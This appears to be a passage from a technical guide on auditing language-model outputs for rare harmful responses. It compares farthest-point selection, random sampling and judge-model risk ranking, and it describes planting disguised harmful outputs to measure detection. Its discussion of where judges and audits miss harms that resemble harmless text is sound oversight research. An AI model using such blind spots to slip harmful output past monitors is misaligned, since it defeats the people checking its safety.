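The formula explains how this could happen. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about each of 100 similar reviews and 66% confident about a nearby review that it gets wrong. Finding that one error earns credit for all 100 neighbours. Errors near the bottom of the confidence range are also easier to find, and the simple method found more of them.

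Maurer and Bennette argue that the useful errors are those that occur more often than the classifier's confidence implies. If people audit 20 predictions with a confidence of 90%, they should expect two errors. Finding six would give a ratio of found to expected errors of 3 and show that the classifier is overconfident there. Their method rewards confident errors and penalises leaving items far from any discovered error. On the pictures of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and of the simple method. On two of the text datasets, all four methods had similar ratios.

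These searches are mainly of historical interest for a harm audit. Most of the classifiers were simple, and their creators made errors common by removing whole categories from the training data. A bandit uses the failures it has already found to choose where to search next. With 20 harmful outputs in 100,000, it might use its entire budget before finding one, unless the first grouping happened to isolate the harm.

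### Farthest-first tests of language models

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) come closer to testing farthest-point selection as a way to find failures. They tested 46 prompt templates, each with many possible inputs, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. At each step, their program samples some candidate inputs and picks the one farthest from the inputs it has already tested.

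Each method's score reflects how early it found the failures, on a scale from 0 to 100 where random order scores about 50. The most successful version measured distance by compression, treating two texts as close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. It improved on random order by 7.24% on average, but results varied a lot between tasks. On a task about following directions, it scored 82.6 compared with 48.3 for random order, but on a logic task it scored 35.6 compared with 49.9.

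Sentence embeddings did relatively well on one of the two collections of prompts. On the other, they scored well below random order on some tasks, such as 36.5 against 48.8 on a task about the order of adjectives. This shows that changing the distance measure can make a useful search worse than random. The failures were wrong answers to ordinary questions, so the study provides little evidence about rare harms.

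One change they made could also help an audit team learn how far a harm extends. Their program measures distance only from inputs that the model handled correctly, so later picks can be close to a failure. In the example with outputs at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, suppose people have read 0, 30 and 12 and found only 12 harmful. Ordinary farthest-point selection next picks 2 or 10, each of which is 2 from the nearest output already read. If the program ignores 12 when it measures distances, it picks 11, which is in the same cluster as 12. The team should still calculate the covering radius from everything that people have read.

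### Reading what a model flags

People can find many failures with less effort by having a model score every output for risk and reading the highest-scoring ones. In a test reported in *Proxy Confidence* (2026), researchers corrupted one tool call in each of an agent's transcripts, and a second model estimated how likely each call was. Checking only the least likely call in each transcript repaired 92% of the errors on one benchmark and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for checking a randomly chosen call.

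On a third benchmark, AppWorld, the same kind of signal had an AUC between 0.39 and 0.47, where 0.5 means no information. Checking the calls that looked worst would therefore have found errors no faster than checking at random, and perhaps more slowly.

Ranking outputs by risk score works worse than random audits when the scoring model misses the same failures people are looking for. Suppose a judge model gives 20 harmful outputs the lowest risk scores. If people read the 500 outputs with the highest scores, they will find none of the 20. If they read 500 random outputs instead, they have a 9.5% chance of finding at least one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes such a case in a collection of 400,000 labelled document images. Many of the labels were systematically wrong, so a model trained on them learned the mistake and was confident about the wrong labels. The researchers who audited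 the collection concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tries to keep the proportion of harmful responses that such a ranking misses below a chosen limit. A judge votes eight times on whether a response is safe, and the share of "safe" votes decides whether a person reviews it. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, safe responses got 83% "safe" votes on average and harmful ones got 5%. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, two versions of the method slightly exceeded the limit.

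About 30% of the responses in SORRY-Bench were harmful, 1,500 times the rate of 20 in 100,000. If 20 of 100,000 outputs were harmful, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 1,000, twice a budget of 500. Limiting the proportion of harmful outputs that go unread is also weak protection against a single catastrophic output. If the limit is 10% and 20 outputs are harmful, two may go unread.

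### An example of splitting 500 audits

Each kind of audit misses something that another can find, so a team may want to combine them. For example, a team with a budget of 500 audits could choose 200 outputs at random, the 100 with the highest risk scores, and 200 by farthest-point selection. The right proportions depend on what the team needs to know.

The team draws the random outputs first, from the whole pool, so that the other selections don't affect the draw. If one of them also has a high risk score, it still counts as random, and the team takes the next output on the risk-scored list instead. To avoid reading 100 versions of one flagged failure, the team can take the highest-scoring output from each of 100 clusters, much as AMPO does with bad responses. Farthest-point selection comes last and uses the other 300 outputs as starting centres.

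Suppose the final covering radius is 0.65, compared with 0.60 for 500 farthest-point picks. In a pool with many effective dimensions, the radius shrinks so slowly that giving up 300 of those picks makes it only slightly larger. The difference would be greater in a pool with hundreds of isolated outliers, where 200 picks may not be enough to select them all.

The next table compares this split with 500 random audits for four invented harms. "Safe" means the judge gives the outputs low risk scores. Where neither of the two targeted parts is sure to find the harm, the table counts only the random part.

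| Harm in a pool of 100,000 | 500 random audits | The split |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ordinary-looking outputs, judged safe | 95% | 70% |
| 5 similar outputs, each more than 0.7 from every harmless output | 2.5% | Certain |
| 20 ordinary-looking outputs, one of them in the risk-scored part | 9.5% | Certain |
| 20 ordinary-looking outputs, judged safe | 9.5% | 4% |

The second row follows from the guarantee for separated groups, since 0.7 is greater than the radius. Both "certain" entries assume that readers recognise the harm when they see it. The split is somewhat worse at finding common harms and far better at finding remote or flagged ones. The harm in the last row will probably be missed either way, because it is rare and looks like harmless text, and the judge doesn't flag it.

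Suppose the team finds no harmful outputs in the random part, nine in the risk-scored part, and three in the farthest-point part. The 200 clean random audits give an upper limit of 1.5% on the pool's rate of harmful outputs. The other two parts show that the pool contains at least 12 harmful outputs, or 0.012%. Dividing 12 by the 500 audited outputs would give 2.4%, which is above the upper limit. That figure reflects how the team chose the outputs, so the team should not report it as the pool's rate.

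Teams with other aims should split their audits differently. A team that must show a failure rate below 1% needs 300 random audits, and all 300 must be free of failures. A team that already knows the rate could drop most of the random audits, but it should keep some because all the other audits depend on the embedding or the judge.

### Checking a finished audit

Several checks can reveal whether the distances and labels behind an audit are reliable. The program has already recorded the covering radius after each pick, so the team can see how much further audits would reduce it. If the radius was 0.66 after 400 audits and 0.65 after 500, another 100 would barely reduce it. If it suddenly fell from 0.9 to 0.65 near the end, the program had only just finished covering a set of remote outputs. The team should also note when each new kind of harm appeared. If the last 50 picks revealed two new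 kinds, more may remain unfound even though the radius has levelled off.

A second embedding can show whether the coverage depends on the first one. The team can measure the covering radius, in the second embedding, of the outputs people have already read. This is more informative than counting the picks two runs share, since the runs may choose different members of the same group. Suppose the radius is 1.1, while a new farthest-point run of the same size on the second embedding reaches 0.7. Some output is then at least 1.1 from everything people have read, in an embedding that may capture something the first one ignores. The team should read that output and any others that are similarly far away.

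Comparing the labels of close neighbours tests whether small distances mean similar harmfulness. People could read the nearest unread neighbour of 50 centres and count how often the two labels differ. If none differ, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 5.8%, by the same formula as for clean random audits. When harm is rare, almost all of these pairs will agree because both outputs are harmless. Reading the neighbours of the harmful outputs is more informative. If five of the 12 have a harmless neighbour within 0.05, harmful outputs are mixed in with harmless ones, and a radius of 0.65 is very weak evidence about the unread outputs. A second person should label the disagreeing pairs, in case one of the labels is a mistake.

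The most direct check is to plant harmful outputs in the pool and see how many the audit finds. The corrupted tool calls in *Proxy Confidence* are an example. An audit team could add 20 known harmful outputs to a copy of the pool, repeat the selection and count how many it picks. If it picks 14, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. Picking all 20 would show only that the rate is probably above 86%.

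The result depends on what the team plants. Garbled or unusual harmful text is easy for farthest-point selection to find, so a test that plants only such text would overstate how many harmful outputs the selection finds. Some of the planted outputs should be harmless outputs from the pool with one dangerous edit, such as a changed dose or a disabled security check. The team should report the detection rate for these separately, because an overall rate of 70% could mean that the selection finds every unusual harmful output and none of the disguised ones.

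Testing the selection takes no extra reading, since a program can check which planted outputs were picked. To test the readers too, the team has to mix planted outputs into their work without telling them. If 14 of 20 planted outputs are selected and readers label 12 of those as harmful, the whole process finds 12 of 20. The team must remove the planted outputs from the results before calculating a rate.

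### What a team can claim

A good claim names the pool, the way people chose the outputs and the evidence for each conclusion. In the example, and with the planted outputs found at the rate above, the team could write:

> People read 500 of the 100,000 outputs the system produced in September. They found no harmful output among 200 chosen at random, so with 95% confidence at most 1.5% of the 100,000 are harmful by our definition. They found 12 harmful outputs among 300 chosen because they were unusual or had high risk scores, so at least 12 of the 100,000 are harmful. Every output is within a distance of 0.65 of one that people read, according to the embedding model named below. If a harmful output is more than 0.65 from every harmless one, people read at least one harmful output within 0.65 of it. Harmful outputs that closely resemble harmless ones may remain unread. In a separate test,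 the same selection method picked 14 of 20 planted harmful outputs.

The sentence about distance omits the word "covered" because many readers would take it to mean that nothing dangerous was left in the pool. The sentence about unread harm should stay even if every check went well, because none of the checks can rule out such harm.

The statement also concerns only what the system produced in September. A prompt can produce many harmless responses before a harmful one, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts this takes 10,000 or more attempts. If a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response and the pool contains only one response to it, there is a 99.99% chance that the pool doesn't include the harmful response. In that case, no method of choosing outputs from the pool can find it.

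A team that wants to make a claim about the system itself therefore has to generate more outputs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses which prompts to run again after a shallow first test to find failures that the test missed. The team could reasonably start with the prompts behind the 12 harmful outputs and their nearest neighbours, then select from the new responses the same way it selected from the original pool.
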